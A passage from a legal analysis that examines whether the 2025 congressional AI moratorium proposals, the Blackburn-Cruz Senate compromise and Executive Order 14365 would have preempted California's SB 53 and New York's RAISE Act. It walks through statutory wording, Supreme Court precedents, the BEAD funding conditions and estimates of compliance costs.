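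In *Dan's City Used Cars v. Pelkey* (2013), the Court unanimously held that federal law did not preempt Robert Pelkey's state-law suit against a New Hampshire company that had towed his car and later disposed of it. The company relied on a federal statute that preempts state laws related to the price, route or service of a motor carrier "with respect to the transportation of property". The Court held that this phrase confined preemption to transportation, while Pelkey's complaint concerned the car's storage and disposal after the towing had ended.

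*Dan's City* is a poor analogy for the argument that a law about developers does not regulate models. Pelkey's claims arose after the regulated activity had ended, whereas a safety framework governs how a developer assesses and releases its models, which is the core of its business. The case is more relevant to "entered into interstate commerce", another limiting phrase that a court would have to give some effect. The Supreme Court has generally read phrases such as "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce", and a model that a company is still training, or uses only internally, has arguably not entered commerce at all. If so, the moratorium would not have blocked some duties that apply before release, including the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers must send to the state.

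Large models have arguably "entered" interstate commerce, because companies train and run them in data centres across several states. But a data centre can be in interstate commerce without every model inside it having entered that commerce. Representative Brett Guthrie, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, seems to have regarded the whole business as interstate. According to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025), he defended the moratorium partly by arguing that AI companies' data centres may take their power from another state. The committee's first version of the moratorium did not contain the wording about entering commerce.

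The closest precedent for the word "regulating" involves the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on workplace benefits. ERISA overrides many state laws but exempts those that regulate insurance. In *Pilot Life v. Dedeaux* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a law regulates insurance only if it is "specifically directed toward" the insurance industry, not if it merely affects that industry. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would pass the same test for AI because they apply only to AI developers.

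In *Kentucky Association of Health Plans v. Miller* (2003), the Court added that the law must substantially affect the bargain between insurer and customer. Its example was a state that requires lawyers to attend ten hours of classes a year. Attending a class is not practising law, but the requirement regulates legal practice because it is a condition of practising and affects the service that clients receive. Publishing a transparency report is likewise a condition of releasing a model. It is uncertain whether the report affects the model enough to count as regulating it, and the answer could differ between a list of supported languages and a summary of catastrophic risks.

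Two differences limit the ERISA comparison. A broad reading of "regulates" saves state laws from preemption under ERISA, but it would have preempted them under the moratorium. Insurance is also a business, so a law about insurers regulates insurance almost by definition. An AI model is a product, so a law could more easily bind its developer without regulating the model.

The moratorium's phrase "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" could be read to cover every kind of regulation, including kinds that neither limit nor restrict. The Court read similar wording broadly in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), where "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act extended the law to policies with discriminatory effects. It read "otherwise" narrowly in *Fischer v. United States* (2024). The criminal statute in that case punished anyone who tampered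 with records or "otherwise obstructs" an official proceeding, and the Court limited the second part to conduct resembling the first. The reasoning in *Fischer* would confine "otherwise regulating" to laws that restrain models in some way, and it is doubtful that a duty to publish information would qualify.

The House version could therefore be narrower than the committee's, even though it has more verbs, because the committee wrote "regulating" with no neighbouring words to restrict it. However, the clause's exceptions counted "documentation" among the requirements a state could not place on AI models, which suggests that the drafters considered paperwork requirements a form of regulation. A court would probably give this evidence more weight than an analogy with a different statute, because it comes from the same section of the bill.

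### Duties that test the distinction

Among the main requirements, the duty to publish a framework gives the states their best argument that they are regulating developers rather than models. It applies to a large developer as an organisation, whether or not the company releases anything that year. One of the ten required subjects is internal governance, and the company could comply without changing a model. But SB 53 requires the framework to apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and much of its content concerns what those models can do and how the company protects their weights. That makes the framework harder to separate from the product than a company-wide policy on workplace conduct would be, and a judge who relied on the word "documentation" in the exceptions would have little reason to separate the two.

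The transparency report is closer to product regulation, because a developer must publish one only when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Most people would say that a law requiring an ingredients list on packaged food regulates food, even though it binds the manufacturer and doesn't restrict the recipe. The transparency report is similar, since it must accompany a particular model and give that model's intended uses and the results of its risk assessments. The states' best answer is that the report appears on the company's website and can cover matters such as contact details, but those are its least important features.

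The claim that the acts only require disclosure is hardest to defend when applied to the duty to follow one's own framework. Suppose a company's framework rules out releasing any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons unless certain safeguards are in place. If the company releases such a model without them, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The state is then enforcing a limit on a model's release, even though the company chose that limit.

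In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), members of a frequent-flyer programme sued over changes to its terms. The Supreme Court held that the airline act preempted their claims under a state consumer-fraud law but not their contract claims, which enforced the airline's own promises rather than a state rule. California could argue that a framework is also a company's own promise. In *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014), however, the Court held that a claim was preempted where state law imposed the obligation regardless of what the parties had agreed. *Ginsberg* looks like the better match, because SB 53 requires developers to make commitments on subjects the legislature listed, even though it leaves the content largely to them, and the state sues to collect the penalty.

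New York's filing requirement would be even harder to defend as a rule about corporate conduct. The disclosure statement contains corporate information, but until a developer files it, the law prohibits the developer from working with models. That restricts the work, if only slightly, so the provision might count as "restricting" even under the narrow reading that *Fischer* suggests.

SB 53's whistleblower rules govern how a company treats its employees, and they would work the same way if the employees were warning about something other than AI. They apply only to employers that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, but a ban on punishing an employee for speaking to the attorney general is an employment rule in any ordinary sense. If a court applied the House text to each provision separately, these rules would have the strongest claim to escape preemption, and the compliance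 duty and New York's filing requirement would have the weakest.

### What officials and lawyers said in 2025

Opponents of the moratorium described its reach as close to total. The California legislators' letter listed state measures on deepfakes, training data, patient communications and children's safety, and said that the moratorium would "wipe out all such efforts". The letter did not name SB 53. It quoted the committee's wording and criticised the definition of artificial intelligence for covering technologies as different as spell-check, robot vacuums and self-driving cars.

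Other critics assumed that rules for companies were covered. The California Assembly Democratic Caucus newsletter *Leading on Common Sense AI Safety* told constituents that the provision would invalidate state laws "passed to regulate the AI industry". *As Congress Considers a Ban On State AI Regs* (2025), from the payments-industry news site PYMNTS, called it a ban on state "regulations on AI developers", a phrase the bill never used. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, believed that it reached state laws on any aspect of AI. Opponents had a reason to describe the clause as broadly as possible, since more people would object if it seemed broader. Axios' *California AI bills advance as Congress considers state-level regulation ban* (2025) reported that 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states wrote to Congress on 3 June to oppose it.

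In a statement carried by the Bangladeshi news agency UNB, Wiener objected to Congress "failing to act while also banning states from acting". He did not suggest that his legislation could survive because it dealt with developers. It would have been odd for him to raise this argument during a campaign to defeat the clause, but California's lawyers would have had strong reason to make it if the moratorium had passed.

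The moratorium's supporters did not offer a narrow reading either. At the committee's session on 14 May, Representative Jay Obernolte argued that entrepreneurs and companies would struggle with 50 different state regimes, according to DLA Piper. Representative Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, said that small innovative companies could not cope with a patchwork of laws that big companies had the resources to navigate. Her argument applies poorly to the current versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because their heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But her concern for small companies does not create an exception for laws aimed at large ones.

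When Democrats objected that a ban on state laws did not belong in a budget bill, Obernolte gave a second account of the clause's purpose. He said the provision was meant to spend $500 million modernising federal computer systems and that the moratorium was "a necessary term and condition" of doing so. On that account it is hard to see why the ban should cover a law about how private laboratories manage catastrophic risk, though the patchwork argument gives a reason to cover it. Obernolte expected Congress to replace the ban with its own legislation well before ten years had passed. NOTUS's *House Republicans Want to Block States From Regulating AI* quotes him as saying, "I hope it's months, not years."

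Lawyers and policy analysts were more cautious about the clause's reach. DLA Piper warned that the language would leave some uncertainty about the scope of preemption. In *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*, MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, expected the courts to decide which laws the measure blocked. After the clause failed, Hung (2026) argued in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that it would have barred all state AI laws, whatever their aim. But he quoted the committee's wording, so his conclusion does not account for the limiting phrase the House added.

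The timing of the 2025 statements also limits what they can show about the two acts. While Congress was considering the moratorium, SB 53 was a much smaller bill, which Axios described in early June as being about AI whistleblowers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reported Wiener's return with a broader safety bill only after the Senate had removed the moratorium. The RAISE Act, meanwhile, still banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. In June 2025, the California bill therefore had a good chance of falling outside the moratorium and the New York bill had almost no chance, although the two laws now share most of their text.

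## Published safety frameworks as a "documentation" requirement

The House moratorium would have exempted some state laws, but its main exception generally excluded laws that placed a "documentation" requirement on AI models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of duties to write and publish documents, so this condition appears to count against both. Its effect depends on how the exceptions fit together, which the drafters did not make clear.

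### The rule of construction, step by step

Paragraph (2) of section 43201(c) contains the exceptions, under the heading "Rule of construction". Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation* (2020) explains that headings can help readers understand a provision but generally do not override its plain language. The main clause opens with "Except as provided in paragraph (2)", so paragraph (2) creates exceptions regardless of its heading.

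In the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1*, as passed on 22 May 2025, the ban "may not be construed to prohibit the enforcement of" two kinds of state rule. One is any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. The other is a law that meets several conditions at once. Taken literally, the text puts a state law through these steps:

1. Does the law limit, restrict or otherwise regulate AI models or systems that have entered interstate commerce? If not, the state may enforce it, and the other steps don't matter.
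2. Does violating the provision carry a criminal penalty? If so, the state may enforce that provision. If not, go to step 3.
3. Is the law's "primary purpose and effect" to "remove legal impediments to, or facilitate the deployment or operation of" AI, **or** to streamline licensing, reporting and similar procedures so that people can adopt AI more easily? If it is neither, the ban applies.
4. **And** does the law avoid imposing any "substantive design, performance, data-handling, documentation, civil liability, taxation, fee, or other requirement" on AI models or systems? If it imposes one, the ban applies unless the requirement comes from federal law **or** from a generally applicable law that treats comparable non-AI systems the same way.
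5. **And** does the law avoid imposing a fee or bond? If it imposes one, the ban applies unless the charge is "reasonable and cost-based" **and** treats AI like other systems that do comparable work.

A law that passes steps 3, 4 and 5 stays enforceable.

The committee version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* (2025) as reported on 20 May, had no criminal-penalty exception. It also split step 3 into two conditions, with a single "and" before the last of its four items. Read literally, this text required a state law both to help bring AI into use and to streamline procedures. A law allowing schools to use AI tutors would have failed because it did not streamline any procedures. The House fixed this by joining the two conditions with "or", but did not change the list in step 4.

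The criminal-penalty exception would not have covered the two acts as written. But because it depends only on the type of penalty, California could arguably have kept the duty to publish a framework by making it a misdemeanour not to publish one, even though that would have been harsher on developers.

### Whether "and" means "and"

If steps 3, 4 and 5 are all necessary, the meaning of "documentation" hardly matters to the two acts. They fail at step 3 because their main purpose is to make developers disclose how they handle catastrophic risk, not to speed up the use of AI. A state ban on chatbots giving medical advice, which involves no paperwork, would also fail at step 3.

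Lawyers writing at the time often treated the conditions as separate exemptions. National Law Review's *US House Representatives Advance Unprecedented 10 Year Moratorium State AI Laws* listed them as kinds of state law that would survive, and IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* described laws that do not "impose a fee or bond" as "also exempt". This reading can't be right, because if meeting any one condition were enough, the moratorium would block very little. All of SB 53 would survive because it charges developers no fee, and so would most other state AI laws. Oddly, the RAISE Act would fare worse than SB 53 because it makes large developers pay a share of the programme's running costs, a charge with no equivalent for comparable non-AI systems.

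A more sensible alternative treats step 3 as one route to safety and steps 4 and 5 together as another. A law would survive if it helped AI into use, or if it placed none of the listed requirements and no special fee on AI. This reading gives the exception for generally applicable laws a real job. A state's ordinary consumer-fraud statute does not have the primary purpose of promoting AI, so under the literal reading the exception would almost never protect it. (What counts as "generally applicable" is a separate dispute, and Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found very little agreement among experts about it.)

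The Supreme Court takes this sort of argument seriously. In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), it interpreted "and" in a list of conditions for a lighter criminal sentence, and it rejected a reading that would have left one item with no effect. But it also held that a defendant had to satisfy every condition on the list, and the literal reading treats the moratorium's exceptions the same way. The House's rewrite also supports the literal reading. It added "or" in two places and kept "and" between the remaining conditions, so the "and" was probably not an oversight.

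A court would therefore probably have required all the conditions, and the two acts would have lost the exception however "documentation" was defined. The list of requirements affects the outcome only under the alternative reading, in which a law that imposes none of them could survive.

### What counts as documentation

Section 43201 does not define "documentation", "performance" or "substantive". The bill's history would not have helped a judge much either, since Hung found only fragments of floor debate on the clause and no substantive committee report.

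In the AI laws of the time, "documentation" usually meant written information about a system. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers of high-risk systems to give their customers documentation, such as through model cards, and the European Union's AI Act requires "technical documentation" of how a company trained and tested a model. A transparency report under SB 53 or the RAISE Act easily fits this meaning because it describes a particular model and can take the form of a model card. The duty to keep unredacted originals for five years is also documentation, in the older sense of record-keeping.

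The safety framework is less obviously documentation. It records how a company intends to behave, including who inside the company is responsible for what, which people would more naturally call a policy. California could have argued that documentation means a description of a product, and that a company's policy on risk doesn't qualify.

The phrase "or other requirement" at the end of the list weakens this argument, because a duty to write a framework is still a requirement even if it is not a documentation requirement. Courts often limit a catch-all phrase to things that resemble the items before it, but these items run from product design to taxation and have little in common except that each is a burden a state can impose in connection with AI. A duty to write and publish a ten-part document about AI models resembles them closely enough.

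The word "substantive" gives the states a better argument. As the first adjective in the series, it most naturally describes every item, so only a substantive documentation requirement would count. Lawyers often use "substantive" to mean the opposite of "procedural", and publishing a document is arguably procedural because it leaves the company free to decide how to build and release its models. But if documentation duties were always procedural, no documentation requirement could be substantive, and the word "documentation" in the list would have no effect.

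The word "substantive" makes more sense if it separates documents with real content from clerical ones. A framework would then be substantive, because the acts specify ten subjects it must cover and New York also requires the developer to describe them "in detail". The large developer's transparency report would be too, since it summarises assessments of catastrophic risk. The basic report that smaller frontier developers publish is more doubtful. Its contact details, release date and list of supported languages look clerical, though its statement of the model's intended uses and restrictions on use is less so.

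The third question is whether the state imposes these requirements "on" AI models, as the list requires, or on companies. This distinction has much less force here than it did for the main clause's verb, "regulating". A model cannot pay a tax, be liable in a lawsuit or write a document, so if "on" excluded duties that companies perform, most of the list would cover nothing. The drafters must have meant requirements on people in connection with models.

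The documentation must still be connected to a model. A transparency report clearly is, because it describes one. A safety framework's connection is looser, but a judge would probably find it sufficient, because only some of the framework's contents, such as internal governance, concern the company alone.

### Following the framework as a performance requirement

In product regulation, a design standard specifies how to build something and a performance standard specifies what it must achieve. For example, a rule that a car must have a certain type of brake is a design standard, while a rule that it must stop within a certain distance is a performance standard. The moratorium lists "performance" immediately after "design", so the word most likely refers to performance standards in this sense.

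The duty to publish does not set a performance standard. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), a case about pesticide labels, the Supreme Court defined a requirement as "a rule of law that must be obeyed" and held that something that merely motivates an optional decision is not a requirement. A company that makes its model safer because its published risk assessment is embarrassing has made an optional decision. *Bates* therefore helps California argue that a publication duty is not a disguised requirement about the model's design or performance, but it doesn't help California rebut the claim that publication is a documentation requirement, because the company does have to publish.

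The duty to follow the framework is different, and the kind of duty it creates depends on what the company wrote. A framework might commit the company to releasing a model only if it refuses at least 99 of 100 test questions about making biological weapons. If the state can fine the company for breaking that commitment, the model must achieve that result before the company can lawfully release it. If the framework promises only that a committee will meet before each release, the duty governs the company's procedure and sets no standard for the model.

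It would be strange if the same section of SB 53 were a performance requirement for a company with a precise framework and something else for a company with a vague one. A court might avoid this by looking only at the statute's text, which sets no result for any model, and so conclude that the duty to follow the framework is not a performance requirement. The duty would probably still be preempted, since an order to carry out commitments about models is hard to exclude from "or other requirement". It is also the most substantive of the publication-related duties, because it can stop a company from releasing a model.

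### One developer's framework, from publication to release

H.R. 1 became law on 4 July 2025. If the moratorium had stayed in the bill, it would have lasted until July 2035 and covered the start dates of both acts. The table follows a hypothetical large developer in 2027. It assumes the reading on which the list decides the outcome, because on the literal reading every duty in the table fails at step 3 anyway.

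| Date | What the developer does | State duty | Label under the list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Publishes a framework with the 99-in-100 threshold | Write and publish a framework | Substantive documentation, connected to all its frontier models | Probably loses the exception; the closest case |
| 1 March | Lowers the threshold to 95 | None; neither act sets a threshold or requires approval | No requirement | Nothing for the ban to block |
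| 31 March | Publishes the new version and its reasons | Publish material changes within 30 days | Documentation | Same as 4 January |
| 1 June | Releases a model with a system card | Publish a transparency report | Substantive documentation, connected to one model | Loses the exception |
| 1 June | Releases it although it refused only 93 of 100 test questions | Follow the framework | Performance, or "other requirement" | Loses the exception |

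A model that refused 96 of the test questions would have violated the January framework but complied with the March one. If the moratorium had barred the state from enforcing both the publication duty and the duty to comply, the company could have changed its framework in the same way without telling anyone.

### The order a court would follow

The moratorium does not necessarily bar a law that loses the exception, because paragraph (2) only takes laws out of the ban. A state law imposing one of the listed requirements is barred only if it also regulates AI models or systems within the meaning of the main clause. IAPP left out this condition when it wrote that such a law "would be subject to" the moratorium.

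A court would first decide whether a disclosure law for developers is a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models. The Supreme Court follows the same order with ERISA, the federal workplace-benefits law. In *Metropolitan Life v. Massachusetts* (1985), it first found that a state law requiring mental-health coverage fell within ERISA's preemption clause, and only then asked whether the exception for insurance laws saved it. Judges sometimes skip the first question when an exception plainly applies, but that shortcut would not work for SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since they probably do not qualify for the exception to AI preemption.

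The word "documentation" would then count against the states again, as evidence that the drafters considered paperwork a form of regulation. The House kept the word in the list when it added "limiting" and "restricting" to the main clause, which weakens the argument that the new verbs narrowed the ban to laws that constrain a model.

The states have two possible responses. First, drafters often include unnecessary words out of caution, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Fort Stewart Schools v. FLRA* (1990), so an exception is an imperfect guide to the rule it qualifies. Second, the presumption against preemption might help if a judge found the text ambiguous and was willing to apply the presumption to an express clause. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* suggested that the presumption could lead courts to confine the ban to laws directly about AI. That would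 protect a general law that happens to affect AI, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act are both directly about frontier AI.

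## The "undue or disproportionate burden" test in the Senate compromise

On 29 June 2025, Senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ted Cruz of Texas added a test to the moratorium under which some state laws would survive only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later. The test applied only to laws that already met the terms of one particular exception, and SB 53 probably would not have qualified. California could also have avoided the moratorium by refusing the federal money the Senate had tied it to.

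### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions out of a reconciliation bill if their budgetary effect is merely incidental to their policy purpose. The Center for American Progress noted that a free-standing ban on state laws was unlikely to satisfy it. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired, offered states money instead. According to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025), the committee's text added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure and made eligibility depend on pausing state AI regulation.

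Congress created BEAD in 2021, and the Commerce Department makes its grants to 56 states and territories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025). The new money was about 1.2% of the programme's existing $42.45 billion. The two parties disagreed over whether a state that turned down the new money would still risk its old grant.

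Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the AI conditions would reach grants already awarded, because the provision let the Commerce Department "deobligate" a grant, meaning take it back, and award it again with the conditions attached. Her example in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* was Utah, which had a $317 million grant that it had not yet passed on to broadband companies. She expected the money to stay frozen until Utah certified that it had stopped enforcing its AI laws. Cruz's side called the $500 million programme "optional" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*.

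A later change to the wording answered most of Cantwell's argument. *The AI moratorium*, by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the department could now take back money for breaking the pause only from a state that had accepted some of the new $500 million. A state that refused the new money would keep its old grant and its AI laws, but one that accepted any of it and then enforced an AI law could lose both grants. The compromise kept this wording.

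Cantwell then made a narrower argument in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. She said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had to approve each state's broadband plan, could withhold approval until the state took the new money. The amendment did not expressly give him that power, but it also did not expressly allow states to refuse the money.

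If refusal was a real option, California and New York had good reason to refuse. In 2023 the Commerce Department allocated about $1.86 billion of BEAD money to California and $665 million to New York. The amendment reserved $25 million of the new money for negotiating bulk-purchase agreements. Assuming the department divided the remaining $475 million in the old proportions, California would have received about $21 million and New York about $7.5 million. California would have been risking roughly $90 for every new dollar. LawAI noted that wealthy states keen to regulate AI, such as these two, could pass on the money while poorer and more rural states might accept it. (Executive Order 14365 later drew on the same programme for leverage, in a different way.)

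### The text and the vote

The compromise appears in *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, from Senator Blackburn's office, and as amendment 2602 in the Congressional Record (2025). For five years from enactment, it would have barred a state that received the new money from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or systems. The pause would have lasted until July 2030 and covered the first four and a half years of SB 53.

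The exceptions kept most of the House's vocabulary but joined it differently. A law could survive in either of two ways:

1. its "primary purpose and effect" was to help bring AI into use or to streamline procedures for doing so; **or**
2. it imposed no "substantive" design, performance, documentation or other listed requirement on AI, unless the requirement came from federal law or from "a generally applicable law or regulation".

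In both cases the law also had to avoid any fee or bond that was not cost-based and equal for comparable non-AI systems. The amendment then gave examples of generally applicable laws, which were the concessions Blackburn had won:

- "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", the usual subject of consumer-protection statutes;
- "child online safety" and, as a separate item, "child sexual abuse material";
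- "rights of publicity", which let people control the commercial use of their identity;
- protection of a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness", along with the documentation needed to enforce it;
- "a body of common law", meaning rules that judges have developed, such as negligence.

The burden test follows this list. The law must be one that "may address, without undue or disproportionate burden," AI models and systems in order to "reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purposes of the law or regulation."

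Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of performers' voices. On the Senate floor, she said there were "problems with the language" and that states had protected children and artists while Congress had failed to legislate. Cruz blamed outside interests, including China and Gavin Newsom, and said the deal would have passed easily if the other side had not backed out. He withdrew the amendment and suggested a voice vote on Blackburn's motion to strike the whole AI section. She asked for a recorded vote, and the motion passed 99–1 early on 1 July. Cruz voted for it, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator to vote against it, according to The Washington Times (2025).

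The Congressional Record shows that Cruz had already withdrawn the five-year text when the Senate voted, so the motion struck the ten-year pause in the underlying bill. The Senate never voted on the burden test, so the 99–1 result is weak evidence of what senators thought of it.

### What the burden test applied to

The burden phrase comes after a list, so it could modify either the last item alone (common law) or every law in the exception. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, preferred the second reading because a comma separates the phrase from the list. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), a case about automatic telephone diallers, the Supreme Court treated a comma in the same position as evidence that a phrase modifies the whole list. The end of the clause also supports the second reading, because it refers to the purposes of the "law or regulation". Those words also open the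 exception, and they would be an odd way to refer to common law alone.

On either reading, the phrase is part of the exception. The ban itself has no burden test, so a state law that placed no burden on developers could still be barred. Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* described the deal as prohibiting any state law that "disproportionately burdens" AI, but the phrase only limits an exception to the ban. Jackson (2025), in *Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Might Only Prevent State AI Laws*, also applied the test to laws that help bring AI into use, which had their own exception with no burden test.

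Supporters thought critics were exaggerating the effect of the phrase. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the list only spelled out what the moratorium already exempted. It also predicted that states would stretch the exception to cover laws that regulate AI under another name.

SB 53 would have had difficulty qualifying for the exception. Its main purpose is not to speed up the use of AI, so it would have needed the second route. The meaning of "documentation" would therefore have mattered more than under the House text, where failing the purpose condition was probably enough to disqualify a law. SB 53's framework and transparency report are probably substantive documentation requirements, which only a "generally applicable" law could impose. SB 53 applies only to companies that train frontier models, and catastrophic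 risk is not on the list of examples. Its ban on false statements has a stronger claim to the exception than its other duties because it resembles ordinary deception law.

The compromise also dropped the House's exception for criminal penalties, so California could not have saved the publication duties by making violations a misdemeanour.

### Two different questions

If a court did treat SB 53 as generally applicable, the law would have to avoid both undue and disproportionate burdens, and the court would need a different comparison for each.

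Whether a burden on AI is "disproportionate" depends on what AI is compared with. If it is compared with other industries, SB 53 fails the test even if it costs little, because AI developers bear all of the cost. Arnold and Bullock applied this reasoning to the ELVIS Act and concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would probably not have survived.

The drafting history supports a decent argument against that reading. The House had exempted generally applicable laws only if they treated AI and comparable non-AI systems the same way. The compromise replaced that condition with the burden test but kept "treated in the same manner" in its clause on fees. A court could infer that the drafters knew how to require equal treatment and chose a looser standard here, under which a state could treat AI differently as long as the extra burden matched the extra risk.

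A burden is "undue" if it is more than the law's purpose justifies. The result depends on whether a court counts everything a company spends on the required work as a cost of the law, or only what the company would not have spent otherwise.

The amendment did not specify who would decide these questions. The Commerce Department would have decided them first when judging whether a state had complied with the pause, but since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) courts do not have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Arnold and Bullock also expected that companies could sue to stop a state from enforcing its law. A coalition of more than 130 groups, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, said states would have to prove the absence of a burden. The text did not assign the burden of proof, but the coalition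 was probably right, since courts usually expect whoever relies on an exception to show that it applies.

### The arithmetic for SB 53

Published estimates of what SB 53 costs developers are hard to find, so the calculation has to use figures for similar rules. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) published an estimate for the 2025 text of the RAISE Act. Its author asked several language models how many hours a frontier developer would need in the first year, and their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810. That text included a safety standard that New York dropped in 2026, and SB 53 has no equivalent to it.

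*How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (Rinehart, 2025) gives an official estimate for comparison. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that companies with the most advanced models send it quarterly reports. It estimated that this would take a total of 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Trade groups called that far too low, and one executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart also lists hourly pay, including $100.61 for a lawyer and a market rate of $395 for a contract software engineer.

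The table makes these assumptions:

- **Hours:** SB 53 takes as long as the rule the estimate describes.
- **Pay:** one hourly rate applies to all the work, although real teams would mix lawyers with cheaper staff.
- **Revenue:** the company earns exactly $500 million. Mayer Brown (2025) gives the threshold as more than that, so every large developer's percentage would be lower.
- **Baseline:** the company would have done none of the work voluntarily.

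| Estimate | Calculation | First-year cost | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule, official hours | 333 × $100.61 | $33,503 | 0.007% |
| RAISE Act, low hours | 1,070 × $100.61 | $107,653 | 0.022% |
| RAISE Act, high hours | 2,810 × $100.61 | $282,714 | 0.057% |
| RAISE Act, high hours at contractor rate | 2,810 × $395 | $1,109,950 | 0.22% |
| Executive's highest figure for the federal rule | None | $815,500 | 0.16% |

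The estimates of hours are the weakest input. Rinehart called his own estimates for other rules "heroic", and for the federal reporting rule one language model gave 280 hours while another gave 1,140. But even if the true cost were ten times the highest in the table, it would be 2.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

The baseline assumption is certainly wrong for the leading developers, because they were publishing safety frameworks and model cards before SB 53. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the required work they already did. If they did half of it, the cost in the third row falls to $141,357. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, the New York bill's sponsor argued that companies had failed to meet their voluntary commitments. The more often they failed, the more SB 53 costs them, because they now have to do the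 work they had been skipping.

None of these figures includes the cost of following the framework. Suppose a company delays a model by two weeks to comply with its framework, and the model would have added 10% to annual revenue of $500 million. The delay costs about $1.9 million ($50 million × 14 ÷ 365), more than any paperwork estimate in the table. California could answer that the company chose the commitment. The developer could reply that the state made a flexible policy enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million.

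To judge whether a burden is undue, a court would also need some idea of the benefit. SB 53 defines a catastrophe partly as more than $1 billion in damage. At a yearly cost of $282,714 per developer, the law's benefit would equal its cost if it cut each developer's annual chance of causing a $1 billion loss by about 0.028 percentage points, or 1 in 3,500, before counting any deaths. That reduction seems small, but there is no good evidence on whether publishing frameworks reduces the risk. If a court accepted the legislature's judgement that it does, SB 53's burden would probably not be undue. The burden would be disproportionate if the court compared it with burdens on other industries, but probably not if the court compared it with the risk.

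### The constitutional test for burdens on commerce

Courts already weigh the benefits of some state laws against their burdens on interstate trade under the dormant Commerce Clause. This doctrine limits state interference with that trade even where Congress has passed no law. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), Arizona required a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, which would have meant building a $200,000 packing plant for a crop worth about $700,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower, holding that a law that treats in-state and out-of-state business alike stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

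The *Pike* test is much easier on states than the Senate's. The challenger has to prove that the burden is excessive, and a law may single out one industry as long as it does not favour local companies. The cantaloupe packing plant in *Pike* would have cost 29% of the crop's value, while the highest estimate of SB 53's paperwork cost is 0.22% of revenue.

*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) makes a *Pike* challenge look even harder. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Producers, most of them in other states, claimed that compliance would raise their costs by 9.2%, but they lost. Four justices thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Three justices, including two of those four, thought judges had no way to weigh economic costs against moral benefits. The Court also rejected a near-automatic rule against state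 laws with large effects elsewhere, though SB 53 might still be vulnerable if California applied it to a company with no connection to the state.

That objection to weighing would have been weaker against the Senate compromise, because Congress would have told judges to do it. Weighing would still have been difficult in practice, and judges would have had more reason to resolve doubts against the state, because the statute would have protected laws only when their burden was neither undue nor disproportionate.

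The White House returned to this language in March 2026, when its framework asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens", as Jung reported. That wording drops "disproportionate" and uses burden to define which laws the ban covers. SB 53 would not first have to qualify as generally applicable, so its low compliance cost would be a direct defence.

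## What the December 2025 executive order calls an onerous state law

Executive Order 14365 threatens states that have "onerous" AI laws with lawsuits and the loss of federal money, but it does not define the word. The signed text, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), leaves that choice to the Commerce Department. Section 4 gave the department 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws, identifying the onerous ones that conflict with the administration's policy of "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". "At a minimum", the evaluation has to identify two kinds of law:

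- laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs";
- laws that "may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act almost certainly do not require models to alter truthful outputs. They do require companies to disclose and report information, so whether they fit the order's other description of an onerous law depends on whether those requirements are unconstitutional. No court has ruled on that for either act.

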